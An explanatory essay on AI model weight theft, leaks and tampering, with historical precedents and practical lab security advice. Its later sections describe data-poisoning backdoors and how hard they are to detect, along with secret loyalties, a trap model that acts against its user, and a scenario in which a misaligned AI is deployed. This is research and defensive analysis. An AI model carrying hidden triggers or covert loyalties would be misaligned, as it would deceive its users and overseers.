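Hendrycks and Khoja answer the general charge that their plan would cause wars by arguing that the danger comes from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without the plan. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that announcing a readiness to attack would reduce the danger. Such an announcement would give other countries good reason to hide their data centres and guard them better, which would make their progress harder to see.

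A theft also weakens this kind of deterrence in a way the critics say little about. Plans to stop dangerous AI by force rest on an assumption that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) discusses: somebody can spot a project at a certain stage, and interrupting it will prevent what comes next. Once a copy of the weights exists elsewhere, wrecking the original project is no longer enough to prevent it. An attacker would have to find every place with enough chips to run the copy.

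### Who would strike first?

A state's fear of losing its position is an old explanation for war. A state that expects to be much weaker next year may prefer to fight now, even if it would rather not fight at all.

A theft could do good as well as harm, because a country that has stolen its rival's model may have less reason to attack. In an example with invented numbers, a country thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival's AI project will leave it powerless, and that attacking the project would reduce this to 10%. It also thinks the attack has a 50% chance of starting a war, which it considers half as bad as becoming powerless. The attack would remove 30 points of risk and add expected harm equivalent to 25 points, so the country attacks. If it had already stolen the rival's best model and thought the danger was only 20%, the attack would remove 10 points of risk and add the same expected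 harm, so it would not attack.

The robbed country had felt safe with a long lead and has just lost most of it. It can't delete the stolen copy, but it can try to destroy the data centre that runs it before the thief trains anything better. Its reason to attack is strongest in the first weeks, when the thief is still getting the model to work. Cyberattacks would tempt it most because they kill few people directly and are hard to trace, but that difficulty also means the country attacked could blame the wrong state.

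This calculation applies as long as a government believes superintelligence is near, even if it is distant or impossible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on getting through the transition to AGI without a strategic disaster, whatever course the technology takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A country confident that it could survive coming second would have less reason to attack and, in the racing model, a lower *e*.

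### The theft in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that includes most of these reactions. In it, OpenBrain, an invented American lab, is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival DeepCent, and China has only about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Chinese intelligence services believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the lab will notice and improve its security. They have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that they may not be able to steal.

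In the scenario AI 2027, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its methods. An AI system that monitors the lab's network detects the transfer too late to stop it. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing to a well-isolated site. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. The White House also sends military and intelligence staff to help guard OpenBrain.

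The theft matters most several months later. By autumn OpenBrain has a much stronger system, Agent-4, and its researchers find evidence that it is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using it. DeepCent is about two months behind, and this narrow lead is the main argument for continuing, though the committee could still choose to stop. In one ending they continue, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other they slow down and regain control.

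This outcome depends most on how quickly AI speeds up AI research. Agent-4 makes about a year's worth of progress in methods every week, so in a two-month pause OpenBrain would lose progress that would once have taken about eight years. At the pace of 2025, a two-month delay would have been a minor setback. The outcome also depends on DeepCent getting a stolen model running quickly and staying close afterwards with far fewer chips, which is possible only because the Chinese government pools the country's computing power. If research were slower or the chips were scattered, the stolen model would lose its value before the committee met.

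At the end of 2025, some of the people who wrote the scenario published a forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one. This changes the scenario's dates more than its reasoning about the theft. The scenario's starting gap of six months has held up well, since most estimates for late 2026 are close to it.

### What Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

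The Soviet theft of atomic bomb designs in the 1940s is a rough precedent. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the British work on an atomic bomb in 1941 and soon began passing information to Soviet intelligence. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. In June 1945 he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its main parts and their dimensions. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, independently reported on the same design, and a machinist named David Greenglass supplied rougher sketches. The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, was a close copy of the one the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki.

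In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In 1951, a US congressional committee had put the figure at 18 months or more. Other historians suspect the saving was smaller, because the Soviet project spent much of its time on work that stolen drawings could not replace, such as finding uranium and building the plants to turn it into plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project's scientific work, reportedly thought the uranium that Soviet teams found in defeated Germany had alone saved about a year. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the project, also feared the stolen documents were a trick, so Soviet scientists had to check much of what the spies had sent.

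The Fuchs case supports the idea that a leading state speeds up when it learns that its lead has shrunk. While Fuchs was passing secrets, American officials didn't know how much he had given away, and the thefts didn't affect how carefully they worked. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one eight weeks later, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, against the advice of the government's scientific advisers.

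The Soviet bomb project also shows that trying to keep a secret can reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. Even so, Stalin made the project an urgent priority only in August 1945, after the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima. He learned the most important fact, that a bomb could be built and would work, when everyone else did.

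The historical record gives less support to the first-strike argument. Some prominent Americans called for preventive war while the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and Truman's government rejected the idea. But the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and expected its monopoly to last for years, whereas a government that learned of a theft of weights might think its lead would last only weeks.

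A description of a bomb is also much more like a lab's methods than its weights. Fuchs's reports told the Soviet Union what to build, but it still needed four years after the war and a vast industry to build it. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only chips to use them. The thief can also check in an afternoon that the file is genuine, whereas Beria's scientists had to do a lot of work to verify the reports. And unlike a bomb, a stolen model that writes software can start helping to design its successor straight away. Espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years out of eight, which mattered a good deal in 1949 but didn't put it ahead. A theft today would save Chinese labs less than the half-year by which they trail. It would matter more only if AI research had become fast enough to fit years of progress into those months.

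## What if the weights leak to everyone, or an intruder alters the model?

A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep the copy to itself, because it doesn't want the lab to notice and gains nothing by arming its other rivals. But a disgruntled employee or a hacker looking for attention might post the weights on the internet, where anyone with enough chips could use them. An intruder might also change the weights in place rather than steal them.

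### Two models that got out

In February 2023, Meta began offering its LLaMA language models to researchers it approved one by one. About a week later, someone posted a link to the model files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. No central server holds the file, so its owner has nothing to shut down. Meta could ask websites to remove links, but it couldn't reach the copies on other people's computers. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to its own page for LLaMA's code.

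Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no proper access to LLaMA, but malicious people could find it if they looked. Universities and established companies tend to avoid files they have no licence to use, so a leak brings fewer of the benefits of openness than an official release.

Nobody has documented any great harm from the LLaMA leak, and Meta published a successor, Llama 2, in July 2023. The next leaked model, Miqu, appeared online in January 2024, and users wondered whether the French developer Mistral had leaked it on purpose, VentureBeat reported. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said on January 31 that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 (Dataconomy, 2024). Miqu still matched or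 beat Mistral's best open-weight model in most early tests, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder.

Mistral had put a watermark in the file, a hidden mark that can help show whose copy leaked. The risk of being identified may discourage a customer's employee from leaking a model, but a watermark can't retrieve a file once it has leaked.

### Who gains from a leak

The strongest states can train capable models or try to steal them. Criminals and small groups can do neither, so a leak changes the most for them. A lone professional hacker with $10,000, the budget of RAND's second class of attacker, would have little chance of getting through a lab's defences. The smallest version of Amazon's Ergo runs on four chips. If a model of that size leaked, the same hacker could run it for 250 hours, assuming each chip rents for $10 an hour.

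A developer that plans to publish a model can first test how dangerous others could make it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI released the models after the researchers concluded that even the retrained version fell short of the level at which the company's rules call for special protection. A developer can also filter the training data, give defenders early access or keep the model closed.

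A leak skips these steps. The leaked model may be one that the lab hasn't finished testing, or a "helpful-only" version, which follows any instruction because the lab hasn't trained it to refuse.

Defenders benefit from published models too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, because the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly for this reason. Their argument supports planned releases much better than it supports leaks.

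### The NSA's stolen tools

The closest precedent for a damaging leak is the release of NSA hacking tools by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which began publishing them in August 2016. Nobody has publicly established who the group was. On April 14, 2017, it released a batch that included EternalBlue, a tool for taking over Windows computers across a network.

Four weeks later, on May 12, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Cyence, a company that models risks for insurers, put the damage at about $4 billion, while other estimates were in the hundreds of millions. On June 27, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that combined EternalBlue with other tools, in Ukraine. It spread around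 the world and wiped computers at companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

Another state had apparently obtained some of these tools before the leak. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which other researchers link to China, had been using versions of them since March 2016. The group attacked a small number of organisations, and hardly anyone noticed. Once the tools were public, two attacks caused billions of dollars in damage within eleven weeks.

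The Shadow Brokers case gives less support to the idea that the weakest actors gain most from a leak. Criminals used EternalBlue, but the two most destructive attacks came from states, and Russia already had many tools of its own. The leak may also have made the tools more attractive to states, because an attacker is harder to identify when using tools that everyone has.

Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the release, reportedly because the NSA had warned the company. WannaCry mainly hit computers whose owners had not installed the update. No update can disable a leaked model, and people can keep using it to look for new flaws after defenders fix the old ones. However, the NSA's tools were easier to use widely than a large model would be, because EternalBlue worked from any ordinary computer without expensive chips.

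### Do open-weight models already limit the harm?

If the best open-weight models are about half a year behind the closed ones, a leak gives everyone the leaked model's abilities about half a year early. The added harm is then the harm people do with the model in those months.

Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, thinks much of the misuse is already impossible to prevent. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), he points out that sophisticated users can turn to open models, which are powerful enough for many purposes. He therefore wants policymakers to focus on the consequences of misuse.

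This reply is strong for a model that a lab has already released and that has no unusual abilities. It is weaker if the thief posts an unreleased model, or one that is further ahead of other models in a dangerous skill, such as hacking, than it is overall.

The reply also fails when defenders need time to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. If the weights of Claude Mythos Preview had leaked on the day Anthropic gave trusted defenders access, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before anyone had fixed them. Similarly, if the Shadow Brokers had released the NSA's EternalBlue tool in January 2017 instead of April, even carefully maintained Windows computers would have had no update to protect them.

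A leak might also release a model that no open-weight developer would publish. A developer can filter knowledge about dangerous germs out of its training data, and a government can restrict the publication of the most capable models. In either case, the public models released half a year later may lack the ability that made the leaked one dangerous. Open-weight developers could also build on the leaked model, as Mistral built on Llama 2, and their next models would then arrive sooner.

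### How someone could plant a hidden behaviour

People who download leaked weights from an anonymous poster can't easily tell whether someone has altered them. Rescorla similarly warns that although running an open model on your own machine keeps your data away from its developer, the model may still behave maliciously if the developer is untrustworthy. A lab faces the same problem with its own model if an intruder has had access to the training data or the weights.

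Suppose a small part of the training text contains an unusual phrase that is always followed by the same kind of response. Training strengthens the connection between the two, as it would for any other pattern. Because the phrase appears almost nowhere else, the remaining text does little to weaken the connection. The finished model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase.

Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor. Planting the text is called data poisoning. Someone with access to the finished weights could get the same result with a short round of extra training, or could replace the whole file with a different model.

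Poisoning training data may not require a break-in, because labs collect so much text from the public web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how outsiders could add text through websites' ordinary posting features. The text would still have to get through the lab's filters.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents taught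 the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text, roughly 600 times less than the older assumption implied. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing model so that it would comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

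Models are easy to teach to produce gibberish, but that behaviour would be of limited use to a spy. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught models to switch from English to German after a trigger, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

A follow-up study found that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to four billion weights on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The agents still ran the attacker's chosen command when the trigger appeared, and the larger models did so more often. On ordinary tests, the poisoned models performed about as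 well as clean ones.

We can't conclude that 250 documents are enough to take control of a leading model. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text, about 240 times as many tokens as the 250 documents contained. The attack still sometimes worked on their largest model with a two-hundredth of that amount. But the leading models are hundreds of times larger and go through much more training afterwards, and no public experiment shows how well a backdoor would work in them.

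### How hard it is to find

A lab that suspects tampering could compare the model with a clean copy or search its training data, but an outside inspector may have neither. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 models with backdoors to see what such an inspector could find. The inspector could examine the weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but didn't know the trigger or whether anyone had tampered with the model.

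Three automatic search methods never found the planted trigger. They found other text that made the models misbehave, which is easy to mistake for success. A simpler method tried a long list of possible triggers and ranked them by effect. It worked whenever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and an inspector couldn't count on having it there. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method reliably exposes every backdoor, though some of the altered models had become unusually easy to manipulate in general, which could serve as a warning sign.

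In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour a particular politician. Outside testing mostly missed this, and they found that checking the training data may work better. A lab therefore has an advantage over its customers if it keeps complete records of its data and an intruder can't edit them.

### When governments and armies rely on the model

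Someone who tampers with a model may gain influence over everything its owner uses it for. If a ministry uses the model to draft policy and an army uses it to plan operations, that influence could be worth more than a stolen copy of the weights.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, discussed this danger with 80,000 Hours. He imagined a contractor that could use a code word to make the American military's AI systems stop working for the military. A hidden flaw in a Boeing aircraft would be serious, he said, but Boeing could gain much less from it. Rob Wiblin added that a foreign military might plant a code word to switch off its opponent's forces, and that no army could accept even a small chance of this.

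Ordinary software already presents a milder version of the problem. Shulman said that Russia and China can search Windows for American backdoors but can't expect to find every one. Sharing source code doesn't solve the problem either, because people have deliberately slipped flaws into open-source projects. He suggested that a government could still get some use from a model it didn't trust by asking it for arguments and evidence, then having its own, weaker model check them, since checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it.

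A lab can undo tampering, unlike a leak, by going back to a clean copy of the model, provided it discovers the change and has kept such a copy. If the intruder poisoned the model at the start of training, the lab may have to train it again, and by then its customers will have acted on the altered model's advice.

### Secret loyalties

The person who tampers with a model might run the company that makes it. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought uses the term "secret loyalties" for AI systems that seem to serve society but covertly advance one person's interests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, list these loyalties among the ways AI could help a small group seize power.

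Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a powerful person at a lab could first build a secret loyalty into the AI systems that do the lab's own research. Those systems would help build later ones and pass the loyalty on, until companies, ministries and armed forces all used models with the same hidden allegiance. A model that advises politicians could slant its advice slightly every day, while one that controls weapons could behave normally until a coup.

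Davidson considers a deliberately planted hidden goal technically more plausible than the better-known fear that an AI will develop one by accident, because somebody is working hard to create and conceal it. Human spies show that an agent can deceive colleagues for years. In early 2025, he thought that AI systems were not yet clever enough to do this, and that testing one with a very large number of different inputs would probably expose the hidden goal.

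The comparison is fair for the technology, but a plotter also has to get past other people. Training a leading model involves many employees, and someone who adds data or changes code may leave a record. Davidson thought inspecting that record was the most promising check. If every step in producing the training data is standard and open to inspection, a plotter can't add anything unseen. He also suggested that a lab should have one team try to plant a loyalty in a model, to test whether the lab's inspectors catch it. These checks will become less reliable as AI systems do more of the research and people review fewer of the steps.

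Even a perfect inspection would fail if someone swapped the approved model for another afterwards. Davidson guessed that the labs' security work mostly aimed to stop people from taking weights out, and that little or none of it aimed to prevent sabotage or a swap from inside. Protection against a swap has to cover the staff who are allowed to change what customers use, including the chief executive.

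### A trap for thieves

A lab could also plant a hidden behaviour in its own model to protect it. Wiblin raised this idea with Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In Wiblin's example, the United States might announce that its most important models would behave completely differently if they detected that another country was running them. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that suspicion of such a trap could deter theft, because a thief couldn't rely on a model that might report back to its original owner or work against the thief. The threat could therefore have some effect even if it were a bluff.

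Dafoe thought such traps might also help with alignment by encouraging research into how to find out what a model is really disposed to do. A would-be thief would have a reason to invest in that research, and the owner would need it to make sure the trap stayed hidden. But he worried that building traps might make models more prone to subtle deception, and he wanted more research before anyone invested in the idea.

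Backdoors are hard to find, which suggests that a trap could work for a while. A state that wanted to put a stolen model in charge of weapons would have a lot more to fear from a trap than one that used the model to write software, since the second state could keep the model on a disconnected computer and check its work. A trap would also do little to deter criminals after a public leak, because those with nothing important at stake could just try the model.

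The trap would also put the owner at risk. Its armed forces would depend on a model deliberately trained to act against its user, and allies would have good reason to refuse it. The model would need some way to detect that it was in foreign hands. An enemy who learned which signs triggered the trap could imitate them on the owner's network and set it off there.

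## What should a lab do first?

Most intruders use ordinary methods, so few would get far enough to set off a trap hidden in a model. RAND's experts thought that a lone professional hacker would do best by attacking outdated software or deceiving employees. A new lab can do a lot about both in its first months, mostly with products that any company can buy.

In 2022, Nova DasSarma told 80,000 Hours how she approached this at Anthropic, which was then a year or two old. The modest aim at this level is to create enough obstacles that an attacker might move on to another target. Her two main recommendations were to give employees company-controlled computers, all of one kind, and a single login for everything.

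### One kind of computer

In a unified hardware fleet, the employer owns every work computer, and its IT staff enrol each one in a management service before anyone uses it. From then on, the computer regularly reports its condition to the service and applies the settings and updates the staff have chosen, which the employee can't switch off.

One of the settings is disk encryption, which scrambles everything on a laptop's disk and makes the key available only after someone logs in. A thief who takes a switched-off laptop therefore can't read its files. Encryption doesn't stop malicious software from reading files while the laptop is in use, because the disk is then unlocked.

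The IT staff can also decide which programs run on managed laptops. Ladish and Heim gave the example of a developer whose browser add-on secretly copies source code. The staff can allow only add-ons they have checked and block a dangerous website for everyone at once. DasSarma also recommended ad blockers, because advertising networks are one of the easiest ways to get malicious code onto an otherwise safe site.

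A unified fleet is also easier to update. Equifax lost its data because it was slow to install a patch. With a unified fleet, staff can test a patch on one kind of machine, send it to all of them and see which ones still lack it. Fewer flaws matter, too, since a flaw in Windows doesn't threaten a company that uses only MacBooks.

Managed laptops also keep work separate from private life. DasSarma imagined buying a plush toy online and receiving a malicious document from the seller. If she opened it on her own computer, the attacker would still have to find a way from there to her work laptop. This protection depends on people keeping the two separate, and a browser that syncs saved passwords between devices can undo it without anyone noticing.

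### One login

Suppose an employee wants to open the lab's code library, and the lab uses single sign-on. The login goes roughly like this:

1. She opens the library in her browser. The library holds no password for her, so it sends the browser to the lab's identity service.
2. The identity service checks who she is, by a password, a physical key or both. It can also check that her laptop belongs to the lab and has the latest updates.
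3. The service gives the browser a short signed message with her identity, the name of the application and an expiry time, often a few minutes away.
4. The browser passes the message to the library, which checks the signature and lets her in.
5. The library gives the browser a session token, a long random string that the browser sends with every later request so that she doesn't have to log in again.

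When she opens a second application, the identity service recognises her browser and can issue a new message without prompting her. Her password never reaches either application.

Without single sign-on, a lab with 500 employees and 40 applications would have 20,000 passwords to protect. People can't remember 40 good passwords, so they choose weak ones or reuse the same one, and someone who breaks into the company that runs the lunch-ordering site may then be able to get into the code library. Single sign-on cuts the number of passwords to 500, one per employee. DasSarma also recommended a password manager to generate and store passwords for any services that still need their own.

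A central login also makes it much easier to remove access. When an employee leaves or someone steals a login, staff disable one account instead of searching through 40 applications. An application may still accept a session token it issued earlier, so the removal is instant only if staff can also end open sessions.

### Keys that a fake website cannot use

The single login now protects everything, so it needs to be strong. A password is not enough, because an attacker can trick an employee into typing it into a fake login page. Many companies also ask for a code from a text message or an app, but an employee can type that into the fake page too, and the attacker can use it before it expires. Attackers can also get texted codes through a SIM swap, in which they trick or bribe a phone company's staff into moving the victim's number to another phone.

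A hardware security key is a small device that plugs into a computer. When an employee registers it with a website, the key creates two linked numbers for that site alone: a private one that never leaves the key and a public one that the site stores. At each login, the site sends a new random challenge, and the browser passes it to the key along with the address of the site the browser is actually connected to. The employee touches the key, which uses the private number to sign the reply. The site can check this signature with the public number but can't produce one itself.

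A fake site can copy the look of the real page but not its address. The security key has no private number for the fake address, so it has nothing to sign with. Even if it did sign, the signature would cover the wrong address, and the real site would reject it. The employee doesn't have to notice the deception, and has no code to read out to a persuasive caller.

Google has had very good results with security keys. It began requiring them in early 2017, having previously relied on one-time codes. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had had no reported or confirmed account takeovers since then among more than 85,000 employees. That claim is Google's own, and it comes without a count of takeovers before the change. A basic key cost $20 in shops, so one for each employee would have cost about $1.7 million.

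An attack on Cloudflare (2022), which runs internet infrastructure and sells security services, comes closer to an experiment. On July 20, at least 76 employees received text messages with a link to a copy of the company's login page. Three of them typed in their passwords. Cloudflare recorded login attempts that used the right password but failed because the attacker lacked the security key. At around the same time, a very similar attack got into Twilio, a communications company. The two companies differed in other ways, but the failed logins are direct evidence that the keys kept the attacker out of Cloudflare.

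Cloudflare also benefited from quick reporting. An employee first reported the messages about a minute after they went out, and two minutes later the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake site. The company didn't reprimand the three employees who fell for the messages, because it believed that people who expect punishment hide their mistakes.

One reader of KrebsOnSecurity objected that security keys only push attackers from fake websites to malicious software and other methods. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, agreed that keys don't stop every attack but asked whether that made them not worth having. Attackers did change methods, as the reader said, and turned in particular to stealing session tokens, but Krebs was right that keys are still worth having.

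### No trusted network

Companies used to trust any computer on the office network, so anyone who had joined it, including an intruder, could open shared files without logging in again. DasSarma pointed out that such an intruder could deceive the building's security guard instead of a senior researcher, if the guard's device connects to the company wifi.

Google stopped trusting the network, an approach it called BeyondCorp. Every application checks the person's identity, whether they are in the office or a café, so an intruder gains very little by getting onto the wifi. Anthropic started during the pandemic, with many people working from home. DasSarma thought this was an advantage, because a company whose employees are all on different networks can't rely on a trusted one.

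Checking identities at every step is most useful under the rule of least access, which lets people and programs reach only what their work requires. DasSarma recommended limiting who has direct access to the weights. Most employees can do their work by sending requests to a running model, without copying the weights.

Old copies of a model need the same care. A lab saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and a late one may be almost as capable as the finished model. DasSarma advised encrypting unused checkpoints and moving them to cold storage, an archive that takes several hours to retrieve a file. The lab can set an alarm for any unexpected request, and the delay gives staff time to respond before a thief gets the file. The decryption key has to be stored somewhere else.

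Alerts can also help detect other suspicious activity. DasSarma said software should raise an alarm if all of a lab's employees are in San Francisco and someone opens files from Omaha. Some criminals avoid such alarms by connecting through servers near their victims. Alarms based on behaviour, such as an engineer downloading far more than usual, are harder to evade. They should catch copying like that of Linwei Ding, who took hundreds of Google's files over about a year, although a patient insider can copy slowly enough to look normal.

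DasSarma also recommended background checks and keeping the organisation small. A background check can turn up a criminal record or a false CV, but it is less useful against someone using a real person's clean identity, like the North Korean engineer KnowBe4 hired. It also can't show who will accept a bribe three years later.

### Would they have stopped the attacks of 2020 and 2022?

On July 15, 2020, attackers tricked several Twitter employees over the phone into giving up their logins, and got past the company's two-factor authentication. According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), some of these employees had no access to the tools for managing users' accounts. The attackers used those employees' logins to read about the company's internal processes, then went after colleagues who did have access. They targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45 and opened the private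 messages of 36. They took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates, among others. Ladish and Heim thought the attackers were probably teenagers.

Security keys would very likely have stopped the first step, because the employees would have had no code to give away. A check that each computer logging in belonged to Twitter would have stopped the second step, when the attackers used the stolen logins on their own computers. If the attackers had talked an employee into installing remote-control software, they would have been working from an approved laptop, and Twitter would have needed limits on what software employees could install to stop them. Stricter limits on access to internal documents would have made it harder to find out whom to deceive next. Twitter tightened access to its tools afterwards and warned users that it would answer support requests more slowly as a result.

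The criminal group Lapsus$ attacked dozens of companies and government agencies from late 2021 into 2022, including Nvidia. It had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and several were minors. In its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, found no sign that a state was behind the group. The table lists the main ways Lapsus$ and similar groups got into companies, with the measures that would have stopped them.

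| How the attackers got in | What would have stopped them | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bought or tricked someone out of a password | Security keys | Keys don't protect a session that is already open |
| Moved an employee's phone number to receive login codes | Security keys | The company may keep text messages as a backup |
| Sent login prompts until a tired employee approved one | Security keys | The company may keep prompts as a backup |
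| Persuaded the help desk to reset a login | A video check of the caller's identity | Fake video is much easier to make now than in 2022 |
| Used a known flaw in software | Fast central updates | Updates have to reach servers as well as laptops |
| Paid an employee or contractor | Least access and alerts | People can still sell the access their job requires |
| Took over a supplier's computer | Managed computers for suppliers' staff | The supplier's own systems stay outside the company's control |

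Security keys appear most often in the table, but they work only if the company switches off the weaker methods they replace. The Board found that these keys had resisted attacks best among the login methods it studied. It also found that expensive security software on employees' computers had done little to protect logins from deception. All the software flaws that the Board saw these groups exploit were well known and already had patches.

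Many victims adopted the measures in the table after the attacks. One began allowing access to its internal systems only from computers it managed, and others introduced hardware keys or stopped sending login prompts. Bribery is harder to prevent because attackers can offer large sums to employees who earn little. Lapsus$ publicly offered telecom employees as much as $20,000 a week for help with SIM swaps.

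Ladish and Heim thought that good security practices could have prevented the Twitter and Nvidia attacks or at least made them much more expensive. The second claim is safer, because attackers who fail by one route can try another. The attackers the Board described also got around device checks by getting their own devices added to a company's trusted list. A lab therefore has to guard the enrolment of a new laptop or key as carefully as the login.

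### When the login provider is the weak point

Single sign-on puts a great deal of trust in the identity service, because whoever controls that service can pose as any employee, much as the hackers with Microsoft's signing key posed as American officials. Many companies rent the service from a specialist such as Okta, which had more than 18,000 customers in 2023.

In January 2022, attackers took over the computer of a customer support contractor for Okta and used it to reach the company's internal tools. The Board concluded that the attackers' ultimate targets were Okta's customers. DasSarma mentioned that the case involved a spreadsheet containing the password to a password manager.

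*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) is the company's own report on the second breach, which is more instructive. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a managed laptop, and the profile had saved the password of a service account, which is meant for software instead of a person. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got the password by breaking into the employee's personal Google account or personal device. The intruder then used it to open files belonging to 134 customers between September 28 and October 17, 2023.

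Some of these files were recordings of browser traffic that customers had sent to Okta for help with a technical problem, and they contained session tokens. The intruder used the tokens to take over open sessions at five customers. One was Cloudflare, whose security keys had worked well the year before. The keys didn't help this time, because the application issues the token after the employee has used the key.

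Okta was also slow to find the cause. The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta did not disable the account until October 17. Its investigators missed the downloads for two weeks because the support system recorded them as a different kind of event from the one they were looking for. Okta later said the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its customer support users (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023).

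Okta responded by blocking personal Google profiles on its laptops and monitoring the support system more closely. It also tied administrators' session tokens to their network location, so that a stolen token should stop working elsewhere. Customers can reduce their own risk by shortening sessions, asking for the key again before a sensitive action and removing tokens from files they send to a supplier. They should also monitor for suspicious activity themselves, since three of Okta's customers reported it before Okta had worked out the cause.

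Only five of Okta's 18,000 customers had their sessions hijacked, so for most companies a central login is still much safer than thousands of separate passwords. A leading lab can't rely on that average, because a state that wanted its weights could break into its login provider just to get them. The people who broke into Okta in 2022 did it to reach its customers. It would make sense for the lab to protect the weights with a further check that the login provider can't pass by itself.

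### When every computer fails at once

A uniform fleet has a similar weakness. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers, many of which had to be repaired by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected computers at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The effects were much larger than that percentage suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services such as airlines and hospitals.

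CrowdStrike's faulty update also affected customers who had chosen to run a version of its program one or two releases behind the newest, so that others would find the faults first. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains that the fault was in a different kind of update, which gives the program new information about threats. The option to wait didn't cover these updates.

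CrowdStrike (2024) promised to send such updates to a small group of computers first and to the rest in stages, and to let customers decide when and where to install them. Suppose a lab with 2,000 laptops sends each update to 20 of them, waits an hour, sends it to 200 more and waits another three hours before updating the rest. A faulty update would probably disable only 20 laptops, but most of the laptops would go without the update's protection for four hours. That delay is fine for an ordinary update but may be too long during an attack.

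A lab could also use more than one operating system. The CrowdStrike fault did not affect Macs or Linux computers, so a lab that kept a few of these could have gone on working. But staff would then have to test and patch two systems, and an attacker would have two sets of flaws to choose from. Keeping a few spare machines that run a different system is probably a better compromise than splitting the fleet in half, because a lab can recover from an expensive day without laptops but not from the theft of its weights.

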